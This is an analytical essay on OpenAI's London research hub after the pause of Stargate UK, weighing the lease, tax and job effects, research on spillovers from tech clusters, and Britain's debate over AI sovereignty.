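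OpenAI also had financial reasons for caution. Bloomberg connected the pause to an effort to rein in spending before the company sold shares to the public. OpenAI had just raised $122 billion, but a company preparing to list has good reason to avoid open-ended projects. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of IT for the British government, accepted that the concerns about energy and copyright were real but thought they were "unlikely to be the whole story". He suggested that OpenAI might also be using the pause to press ministers for more support.

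If OpenAI meant the decision to apply pressure, it did so at little expense. The government called the decision disappointing and said it was still talking to OpenAI. There is no sign that OpenAI paid a penalty, and the wording of the launch announcement seems to have given no one grounds for a claim.

### The site visits, and where the project stands

In July 2026 *The Guardian* reported that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key Stargate UK site before announcing the project. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, also mentioned an earlier investigation that found the site of a planned supercomputer was still a scaffolding yard. That yard was probably the Loughton site, which Nscale had said would house Britain's largest AI supercomputer. This would make it part of Microsoft's deal rather than OpenAI's.

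A customer that rents computing may reasonably leave the builder to inspect the land, but OpenAI had put its own brand on this project and launched it during a state visit. The finding and the missing planning applications suggest that OpenAI announced the project at a very early stage, though the finding doesn't prove that the company never meant to go ahead.

OpenAI has not announced a restart. In September 2026, Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reported that the Loughton site might not get enough power for years. Microsoft, whose agreement to lease computing capacity there was firmer than OpenAI's commitment, pulled out the following month, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026) reported that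 Nscale said it was still committed to the site.

Loughton makes OpenAI's explanation more believable, since another large American company, Microsoft, also gave up on a British data centre within months. It also shows the risk of relying too much on wording, because Microsoft's "commitment" lasted only about six months longer than OpenAI's plan to "explore".

### Researchers in one country, computers in another

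A company can expand a research office in a country while pausing a data centre there, because AI researchers don't need to be near the computers they use. Someone in London can write the code for an experiment, send it to a data centre in Texas and get back charts and sample answers. A signal takes about 0.04 seconds to travel that far through optical fibre, and the files are usually small.

Chips used in a large training run need to be near each other because thousands of them constantly exchange results, and long distances would slow the run. This is partly why companies build enormous single sites. According to *OpenAI partners with Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and more*, OpenAI's data centres in Abilene, Texas, have a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. That is about 18 times what Stargate UK would have needed at full size. OpenAI's London researchers presumably use computers abroad already,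 because the British company's accounts leave almost no room for computing costs.

A company that can put its computers almost anywhere will look for cheap power. Suppose electricity costs 5p per kilowatt-hour in one country and 20p in another, roughly the ratio between American and British prices. A 67-megawatt data centre running all year uses about 587 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about £29m at the lower price and £117m at the higher one. Researchers in London would notice no benefit from the extra £88m. An office uses so little electricity that the same price difference hardly matters compared with its wage bill.

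OpenAI's plan for Norway, one of the cheap countries, was more ambitious. *Introducing Stargate Norway* described 230 megawatts and 100,000 chips by the end of 2026, with Nscale again as the builder. But OpenAI wrote that it "welcomes the opportunity" to be one of the first customers, which is no more binding than what it promised Britain.

Stargate UK was meant for customers whose data has to stay in Britain. The pause therefore affected hospitals, banks and government departments, and any hopes of national control over AI, more than it affected the research hub. But none of OpenAI's British promises guarantees the London researchers computing time, and a bigger team would get little done without enough of it.

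### The King's Cross lease

OpenAI's February announcement of the hub was only a statement of intent, so vague that the company could delay the hub for years without clearly breaking a promise. The lease announced on 13 April 2026, four days after the pause, is a much firmer commitment. OpenAI took 88,500 square feet in two buildings at Regent Quarter in King's Cross, Jahn Court and the Brassworks, and RTÉ reported that the company expected to open the office in 2027. The landlord is Endurance Land, part of the Nan Fung Group, according to Ashurst, the landlord's law firm.

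OpenAI had previously preferred an office that would be easier to leave. Estates Gazette's *OpenAI picks Fora's York House for first overseas HQ* reported that OpenAI was close to a deal for space in a building run by Fora, which lets flexible offices. Companies typically rent such offices furnished and for short periods, whereas a lease on two whole buildings usually lasts longer and the tenant often has to spend heavily on fitting them out.

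Neither OpenAI nor the landlord has announced the length of the lease, the rent or any break clause, a term that lets a tenant leave early on a set date. Osborne Clarke (2026), the law firm that advised OpenAI, didn't disclose them either. More details may become public because leases longer than seven years must be registered under English law and the public can buy copies, although companies can ask the Land Registry to withhold sensitive terms.

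A nearby deal gives some idea of what the lease might cost. The data company Databricks took 136,300 square feet in central London for 15 years, with an option to leave after ten, at £14.1m a year, according to Derwent London's *Network building fully pre-let*. That is about £103 per square foot. On the same terms, OpenAI would pay about £9.2m a year, or £92m over the ten years before it could leave. The real figures could easily differ, since the buildings aren't the same and landlords often give new tenants several months rent-free.

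£92m would be about a third of what OpenAI's London staff cost in 2025, going by the accounts that Ingham reported, so it would be a less serious sum for OpenAI than for most tenants. OpenAI could probably also recover some of the money by finding another tenant, since AI companies have taken more than 300,000 square feet near King's Cross and Euston since the start of 2025, according to CoStar's *AI firms plug into UK offices as leasing accelerates*. But a slump in AI might push OpenAI to leave just as those companies stopped renting.

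Phoebe Thacker, OpenAI's London site lead, said the investment reflected a "long-term commitment to the UK". As far as is publicly known, the lease requires OpenAI to pay rent but not to do research in the building.

### Does the pause cast doubt on the hub?

OpenAI's record in Britain gives reasonable grounds to doubt its commitment to the hub. It announced a large British project with ministers' approval, gave few details, and shelved it within seven months. It had announced the hub in much the same style before pausing that project. OpenAI is cutting its spending plans and could cut the hub too. At the very least, an OpenAI announcement is not evidence that a project will happen.

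But OpenAI signed the lease while it was cutting back, in the same month that it paused Stargate UK. Its reasons for the pause also mostly don't apply to an office. High electricity prices don't make researchers much more expensive, and an office doesn't have to wait years for a grid connection as large as a data centre's. OpenAI wants to hire people who live in London and may not move, whereas it can run much the same chips in Texas.

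The two kinds of project also require money at different times. A data centre's developer must secure the land, power and chips before the first customer can use it, and usually wants a long contract from that customer to justify the expense. OpenAI can hire for a research group one person at a time and stop whenever it likes. The main risks for the group are that rivals hire the best people, or that headquarters takes back the important work, as Google did with much of Gemini.

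OpenAI has also tied its reputation in Britain more closely to the hub. In its statement on the data centre pause, it said London was its largest international research hub directly before saying that it supported the government's ambitions for AI, according to Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment*. Because OpenAI used the hub to soften the bad news about the data centre, abandoning both would be more embarrassing.

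So the pause is only weak evidence that OpenAI will give up on its London office. The greater danger is that the research group will quietly decline. Journalists could check Cobalt Park for planning applications and builders, but they have no such way to count OpenAI's researchers.

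## Whether the hub benefits Britain

Liz Kendall and Sadiq Khan welcomed the hub without explaining in any detail how Britain would gain from it. The law firm CMS was more specific, and expected "a significant injection of resources and capital" and new high-value research jobs. Put together from statements like these, the case has four premises:

- the hub creates well-paid jobs, which bring in tax
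- what OpenAI's researchers know spreads to other firms in Britain
- the hub keeps talented people in the country
- having them here gives Britain more say over AI

All four claims are about the difference the hub makes, so the right comparison is with a Britain where OpenAI had put these researchers elsewhere.

### Jobs and tax

The King's Cross office has room for about 344 more people than OpenAI employed in London in April 2026. Very few of the people who fill those places would otherwise be out of work, so most will be changing employer.

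Suppose OpenAI hires three researchers at £300,000 a year each. One comes from abroad, another was a lecturer at a British university on £60,000, and the third earned £250,000 at DeepMind. At 2025–26 rates, income tax and National Insurance (including the employer's part) come to about £170,000 for each of them. The table compares that with what the state would have received if OpenAI had not hired them, to the nearest £10,000.

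| Hired from | Tax without OpenAI | Extra tax with OpenAI | Change in the number of AI researchers in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abroad | £0 | £170,000 | One more |
| A British university | £20,000 | £150,000 | None, but one fewer teacher |
| DeepMind | £140,000 | £30,000 | None |

The recruit from DeepMind adds less than a fifth as much tax as the one from abroad. But if DeepMind fills the empty post with someone from overseas at the same salary, Britain gains another £140,000 and one more researcher, the same result as if OpenAI had hired abroad. DeepMind can probably replace people, since it has been hiring them faster than it loses them. The figure for the foreign recruit may be too high, because someone willing to move to London for OpenAI might have moved there for Anthropic.

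If OpenAI's London research group grew from 30 people to 80 and all 50 newcomers came from abroad, they would bring in about £8.5m a year. Tax on their shares could more than double that, because shares made up most of OpenAI's London staff costs in 2025. The money would be useful but a very small part of the national budget. The company's tax bill, reported with its accounts, was of a similar size.

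Most of the direct gain also goes to London, the part of Britain that needs it least. The city already has 57 of the country's 100 fastest-growing private technology firms, according to a Sunday Times ranking that City AM cited in its report on the hub. An office in King's Cross can help Sunderland or Swansea through national taxation, but it is hard to see how those places would be the first to benefit, as Kendall hoped they would be.

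### Keeping researchers in the country

The tax figures apply only if the DeepMind researcher would otherwise have stayed at DeepMind. If the researcher would instead have taken a job in California, OpenAI's London office saves Britain the whole £170,000 and keeps the researcher in the country.

The extra tax Britain collects depends heavily on how many of the hub's recruits would otherwise have emigrated. If OpenAI hires ten researchers from DeepMind who would all have stayed in Britain anyway, the extra tax is about £300,000 a year. If two of the ten would have emigrated, it is about £580,000. Nobody has published an estimate of how many would have left, but some senior people at Google did move to California, so the number is probably not zero.

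But OpenAI is no longer the only alternative to DeepMind. *The New Palo Alto Guidebook* (2026), by the London venture investor Phoenix Court, lists Meta, the self-driving company Wayve and the video company Synthesia among the area's firms, with Anthropic and Jeff Bezos' Project Prometheus planning to join them. Someone who wants to leave DeepMind can find another employer within walking distance. This helps London keep people, but it means any one company makes less difference.

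A foreign company's office can also help people leave Britain. The American L-1 visa, which has no lottery, lets a company transfer a manager or specialist who has worked for it abroad for a year. A British researcher who could not get an H-1B visa could join OpenAI in London and move to San Francisco a year later.

### Moretti's inventors

The claim that knowledge spreads depends on researchers making people nearby more productive. The best-known evidence is the economist Enrico Moretti's *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021), which followed 109,846 American inventors through their patents. Inventors are very concentrated, and the ten largest computer science clusters had 69% of American inventors in that field. Moretti asked whether inventors produce more patents when more people in their field are in the same city.

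Moretti allowed for lasting differences between inventors, in effect comparing the same person's output when the local cluster was larger and when it was smaller. Comparing Silicon Valley's inventors with everyone else's could mislead, because gifted people may choose to live there. Wiebe (2026), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors: Comment*, gives the main result as an elasticity of 0.0676, based on patents filed between 1971 and 2007, so when a cluster grows by 10%, each inventor in it produces about 0.65% more patents.

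Suppose London has 1,000 frontier AI researchers and another 100 arrive from abroad. If Moretti's figure applied, the original 1,000 would together produce as much extra work as six or seven more researchers would. Britain would therefore gain roughly one extra researcher's work for every 15 arrivals, on top of the work the arrivals do themselves. If OpenAI hires its researchers from DeepMind, the cluster doesn't grow and the estimate implies no gain.

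Even this modest effect may not exist. Patents could also rise with cluster size because inventors whose careers are taking off move to big clusters, or because a local subsidy both attracts inventors and pays for more research. Moretti tested for both explanations, but Wiebe found that both tests were faulty.

To test whether inventors' output was already rising before they moved between cities, Moretti compared their patents before and after the move. If the cluster itself helps, output should jump after a move to a larger one and not rise beforehand. But Moretti's model didn't use the change in cluster size that a move brings. When Wiebe corrected this, moving to a bigger cluster had no detectable effect.

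To account for local subsidies, Moretti used changes in the number of inventors in other cities, which a local subsidy shouldn't influence. The code was supposed to subtract each city's number in one year from its number in the next, but it didn't sort the data by city, so it subtracted one city's number from another's. After this error was corrected, the result was no longer statistically significant.

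*Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe's blog post about the comment, lists eight smaller problems. One is with how Moretti measured the quality of patents, which was by how often later patents cited them. The logarithm of zero doesn't exist, so Moretti's code added 0.00001 to every count before taking logarithms. Because that number is so small, going from no citations to one counts two and a half times as much as going from one to a hundred. Wiebe used more standard methods and found that quality *fell* as clusters grew. One possible reason is that big firms locate in big cities and file patents mainly for use in lawsuits.

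Clusters may still have an effect despite Wiebe's findings. The patent data may misrecord some moves, which would hide a real effect, and one of Wiebe's other corrections made the link with cluster size much stronger in the largest clusters. Wiebe's advice was "don't update too much on this paper", which seems right. Bigger clusters still correlate with more patents, but that isn't good evidence that adding researchers to London makes the others more productive.

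An idea from OpenAI's London hub may also help someone in California long before it helps a British start-up. Giroud, Liu and Mueller (2024), in *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters*, found that firms with sites in several clusters carry gains from one to another. OpenAI shares its methods with its researchers in San Francisco, where most of them work, but keeps many of those methods secret from its neighbours in King's Cross. Californian methods reach London in the same way, but Britain benefits from them mainly when people leave OpenAI and take what they have learned with them.

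### When professors leave for industry

The Treasury's apparent gain from the university lecturer in the tax example leaves out any effect on the lecturer's students. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024) studies what happens to students' start-ups when AI professors move to industry.

Gofman and Jin used LinkedIn profiles to find 211 tenured or tenure-track AI professors who left North American universities, fully or partly, between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 joined companies and 62 founded start-ups. Google and DeepMind together hired 22, more than any other employer. Gofman and Jin then counted AI start-ups founded by people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018, and tested whether universities that had lost a larger share of their AI professors produced fewer founders. They controlled for permanent differences between universities,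 changes over time that affected all of them, and the ranking of each computer science department.

The effect came from tenured professors who left four to six years before a student graduated, which for many students was before they enrolled. When such departures from a university rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between universities and years), the number of AI founders among its graduates fell by nearly 5%. Those who did found companies raised about 20% less early funding, or $1.66m less on average. Departures in the three years before graduation had no significant effect, nor did departures of untenured staff.

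Gofman and Jin think the students learned less about AI. Departures during the students' time at university did not have the largest effect, though they should have if professors were taking their best students with them. The 87% of founders who had set up in another city were affected more than those who stayed nearby, whereas a problem with the local economy should have hurt nearby start-ups more. Other IT start-ups from the same universities showed no decline, so the universities were not getting worse in general.

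This is better evidence than Moretti's on the question it addresses, though universities didn't lose professors at random and LinkedIn misses some of them. The average university in the sample produced only 0.667 AI founders a year, so a 5% fall would mean about one fewer founder every 30 years. Most of the loss would be at a few leading universities. Stanford alone produced 125 founders in nine years, and the effect was stronger at universities with a top-ten computer science department.

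Losing a professor also has some benefits. The start-ups that professors founded raised $23m on average in less than two years. A third of the 211 professors kept a university post and could go on teaching, although Gofman and Jin count these partial departures as losses too.

### From America to London

Moretti's patent data end in 2007, three years before DeepMind was founded, and patents are a poor measure of frontier AI research because companies keep many of their methods secret instead of patenting them. Non-compete clauses, which California does not enforce, slow the spread of ideas between rivals in London. Even if Moretti's estimate is correct for America, the effect in London would probably be smaller, at least until the British government carries out its promised reform of non-competes.

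Gofman and Jin's findings depend on students learning advanced AI from a small number of specialists whom universities can't pay at industry rates. This is true in Britain as well as America, so their study is the more relevant of the two. But it applies to OpenAI only if the company hires professors. OpenAI has talked mainly about recruiting from DeepMind, and someone who joins straight after a doctorate isn't leaving a teaching post. London may also make part-time arrangements easier, because University College London and Imperial are a short journey from King's Cross.

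There is less British research on the question. *Code, capital, and clusters*, a Cambridge study published in August 2026, used company records and other data on British AI businesses from 2000 to 2024. It found that 41.3% of them were in London, and that the main drivers of a firm's revenue were its size and how heavily it specialises in AI. It does not show whether the arrival of an American laboratory nearby raises a British firm's revenue.

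### Pay and office space

The hub's drawbacks for other firms are clearer than its benefits. Constantin's *US AI giants are flocking to London* argued that the American companies were bidding up the talent British start-ups need. Anthropic was offering London engineers up to £630,000 a year in April 2026, according to City AM. With employer's National Insurance, one engineer on that salary costs about £724,000 a year, so a start-up that had raised £5m could employ only six for a year, even if it spent the money on nothing else.

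Start-ups don't usually try to match such salaries. They offer more freedom and a larger share of a smaller company, and they hire people the big laboratories have overlooked. Their public complaints in 2026, such as the founders' open letter in September, were partly about contracts that stop them from hiring people who already want to join.

British universities seem to have commented less on OpenAI's hiring specifically, but they are even less able than start-ups to compete on pay. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal and a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2017 that universities and governments also need AI experts but "could never match the salaries being paid in the private sector" (quoted in Gofman and Jin).

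According to Constantin's figures, AI companies took more than four times as much London office space in the first four months of 2026 as in all of 2024, and another 288,000 square feet were under offer. OpenAI's lease accounts for about 16% of the space taken. But AI is only part of the demand for offices. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI’s office land grab* says around 30 large companies were each looking for more than 100,000 square feet, and quotes a developer's warning that there would not be enough space for even half of them to move.

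A start-up with 15 people doesn't compete for 100,000 square feet, but it may suffer indirectly. The law firm expects companies that can't get the best buildings to settle for second-hand ones, which would help the landlords of those buildings and hurt their smaller tenants. OpenAI has also freed some space, and a start-up now occupies its old flexible office on Pentonville Road.

Investors mostly see the new arrivals as good news. British start-ups raised $7.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 60% more than a year earlier, and AI companies got 74% of it, according to MoneyWeek's *London's King’s Cross*. The article calls the area a cluster in Moretti's sense, where skilled workers attract capital and capital attracts more skilled workers. The funding figures make it hard to argue that the American companies are depriving British start-ups of money, but start-ups with more money and the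 same shortage of engineers may just pay more for each one. Very large deals can also dominate the totals. The $1.1 billion behind Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's new company, equals about a seventh of that quarter's funding for the whole country.

### Staff who leave to found companies

Supporters of the hub reply that big laboratories train the founders of later start-ups, and DeepMind is their best example. Its former staff founded both Ineffable Intelligence and Inherent Labs, the start-up behind the open letter. Gofman and Jin cite broader evidence from Babina and Howell, who found that when companies spend more on research, more of their employees go on to start businesses.

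The reply is sound for DeepMind, but OpenAI's London office is much younger and smaller, and unvested shares give many of its staff a reason to stay for now.

The founders may also go elsewhere. Dust, which helps companies build AI assistants, has moved into OpenAI's old London office. Norman (2026) reported in *OpenAI alum moves into ChatGPT maker's old office in UK push* that a former OpenAI engineer founded it with a colleague in 2023. But they founded it in Paris, where it still has its headquarters, and London is its third office, after Paris and San Francisco. Dust plans to hire a British team that includes more than salespeople, so Britain still gets some jobs.

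An American laboratory in London immediately raises the salaries start-ups have to pay, but some of its staff may leave years later to found companies. Whether start-ups gain overall depends mostly on whether OpenAI brings people to Britain. If most of its recruits were already working in London, start-ups face another rich competitor for the same people, and the future founders might have left DeepMind to start companies anyway.

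### Hosting researchers and controlling AI

The last premise is that the hub gives Britain more say over AI. UKTN wrote that OpenAI's decision could suggest deeper ties between the company and the British government. Close ties may help ministers get meetings and early information, but several kinds of control can matter to a country.

Britain can tax researchers who work in London and apply its employment law to them. CMS argued that developing frontier models in Britain may also bring more questions about data and compliance under English law. If a British company employed the researchers, Britain would have more influence over the company's directors and could try to block a foreign takeover. Owning a model means having a copy of the trained system and the right to run it, so nobody can withdraw it. An owner that also has its own computers can run the model when foreign suppliers have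 other priorities.

OpenAI's hub gives Britain only the researchers. The American parent company probably owns the results of their work, and OpenAI has paused Stargate UK, which would have put some of the computers in Britain.

Anthropic's office in Euston did not give British companies priority access to Mythos, a model the company considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic had about 200 staff in London in 2026 when it restricted the model to a limited group of organisations. Most of the outside organisations that got access were in the United States, and Nolan (2026) wrote in May that European executives were eager for it.

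DeepMind is a more awkward case for both sides. People who want British-owned AI can blame its sale to Google for the recent shift of daily control to California. But DeepMind was British-owned until its founders and investors sold it, and they had good reasons to accept Google's money and computers.

### Two views of what Britain needs

The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister and cabinet, warned AI minister Kanishka Narayan in a July 2026 letter that Britain risked becoming "a high-value AI customer" with little influence over the technology. It recommended that the government map the country's AI infrastructure, put one official in charge of coordinating investment and test British models in public services such as healthcare (Koopman, 2026, *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*). The council also suggested considering an open-source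 British model that the Alan Turing Institute has proposed.

The council defines AI sovereignty as having enough influence to pursue the country's own priorities, according to EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026). It also wants Britain to have trusted access to leading foreign models rather than make everything itself. It asked ministers to decide "where national capability matters" and "where dependence is acceptable". On that view, OpenAI's hub could be welcome, but ministers would still have to make those decisions.

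Industry groups went further. In September, British technology bosses asked the government for more than £20 billion for AI infrastructure under national control (Koopman, 2026, *'Resilience or reliance'*). UKAI, a trade body, called the government's approach too fragmented and wanted a single plan. The quotation in the title of Woollacott (2026), *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*, comes from that debate. Both groups have a commercial interest, since British companies would receive much of the money, but they could still be right about Britain's dependence.

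Ministers tend to assume, when they welcome each new office, that its presence in Britain is enough, though few people argue this outright. The view is defensible because a British company at the frontier would need billions of pounds a year and would still depend on American chips. Britain can spend much less and still attract researchers, tax them, buy the best models from whoever makes them, and test those models through the AI Security Institute. But this assumes that the best models will always be for sale, which is harder to take for granted now that Anthropic has restricted Mythos.

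### What the government is paying for

Government policy in late 2026 tries to do both. In June, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a strategy for British-controlled computing to support home-grown AI start-ups, along with £1.1 billion for the chip industry, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026). The government had already set up the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund to back British AI companies, and the fund chose mostly London firms for its first group, according to 150sec's *London Kings Cross*.

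Andy Burnham's government added £60m to the fund just before the October Budget, with new money for chip design in Edinburgh and a training centre in Manchester. Narayan explained in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas."

The word "entirely" matters because the same package relied on American companies. It included a £100m AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. Koopman (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic back £100m UK AI biosecurity lab* that OpenAI and Anthropic would give the lab up to £200m in credits for using their models. This is a real benefit of good relations with the companies, though the credits probably cost them much less than £200m to provide, and a lab that builds its methods around their models will still need those models when the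 credits run out. It isn't obviously a benefit of the research hub, because OpenAI can give credits to a British lab without employing researchers in Britain.

The fund's £560m is about 4% of what OpenAI spent on research and development worldwide in 2025. It can help start-ups in areas where small teams do well, but it can't pay for a British rival to OpenAI. Most of the companies it supports will be in London, trying to hire the same researchers that OpenAI wants for King's Cross.
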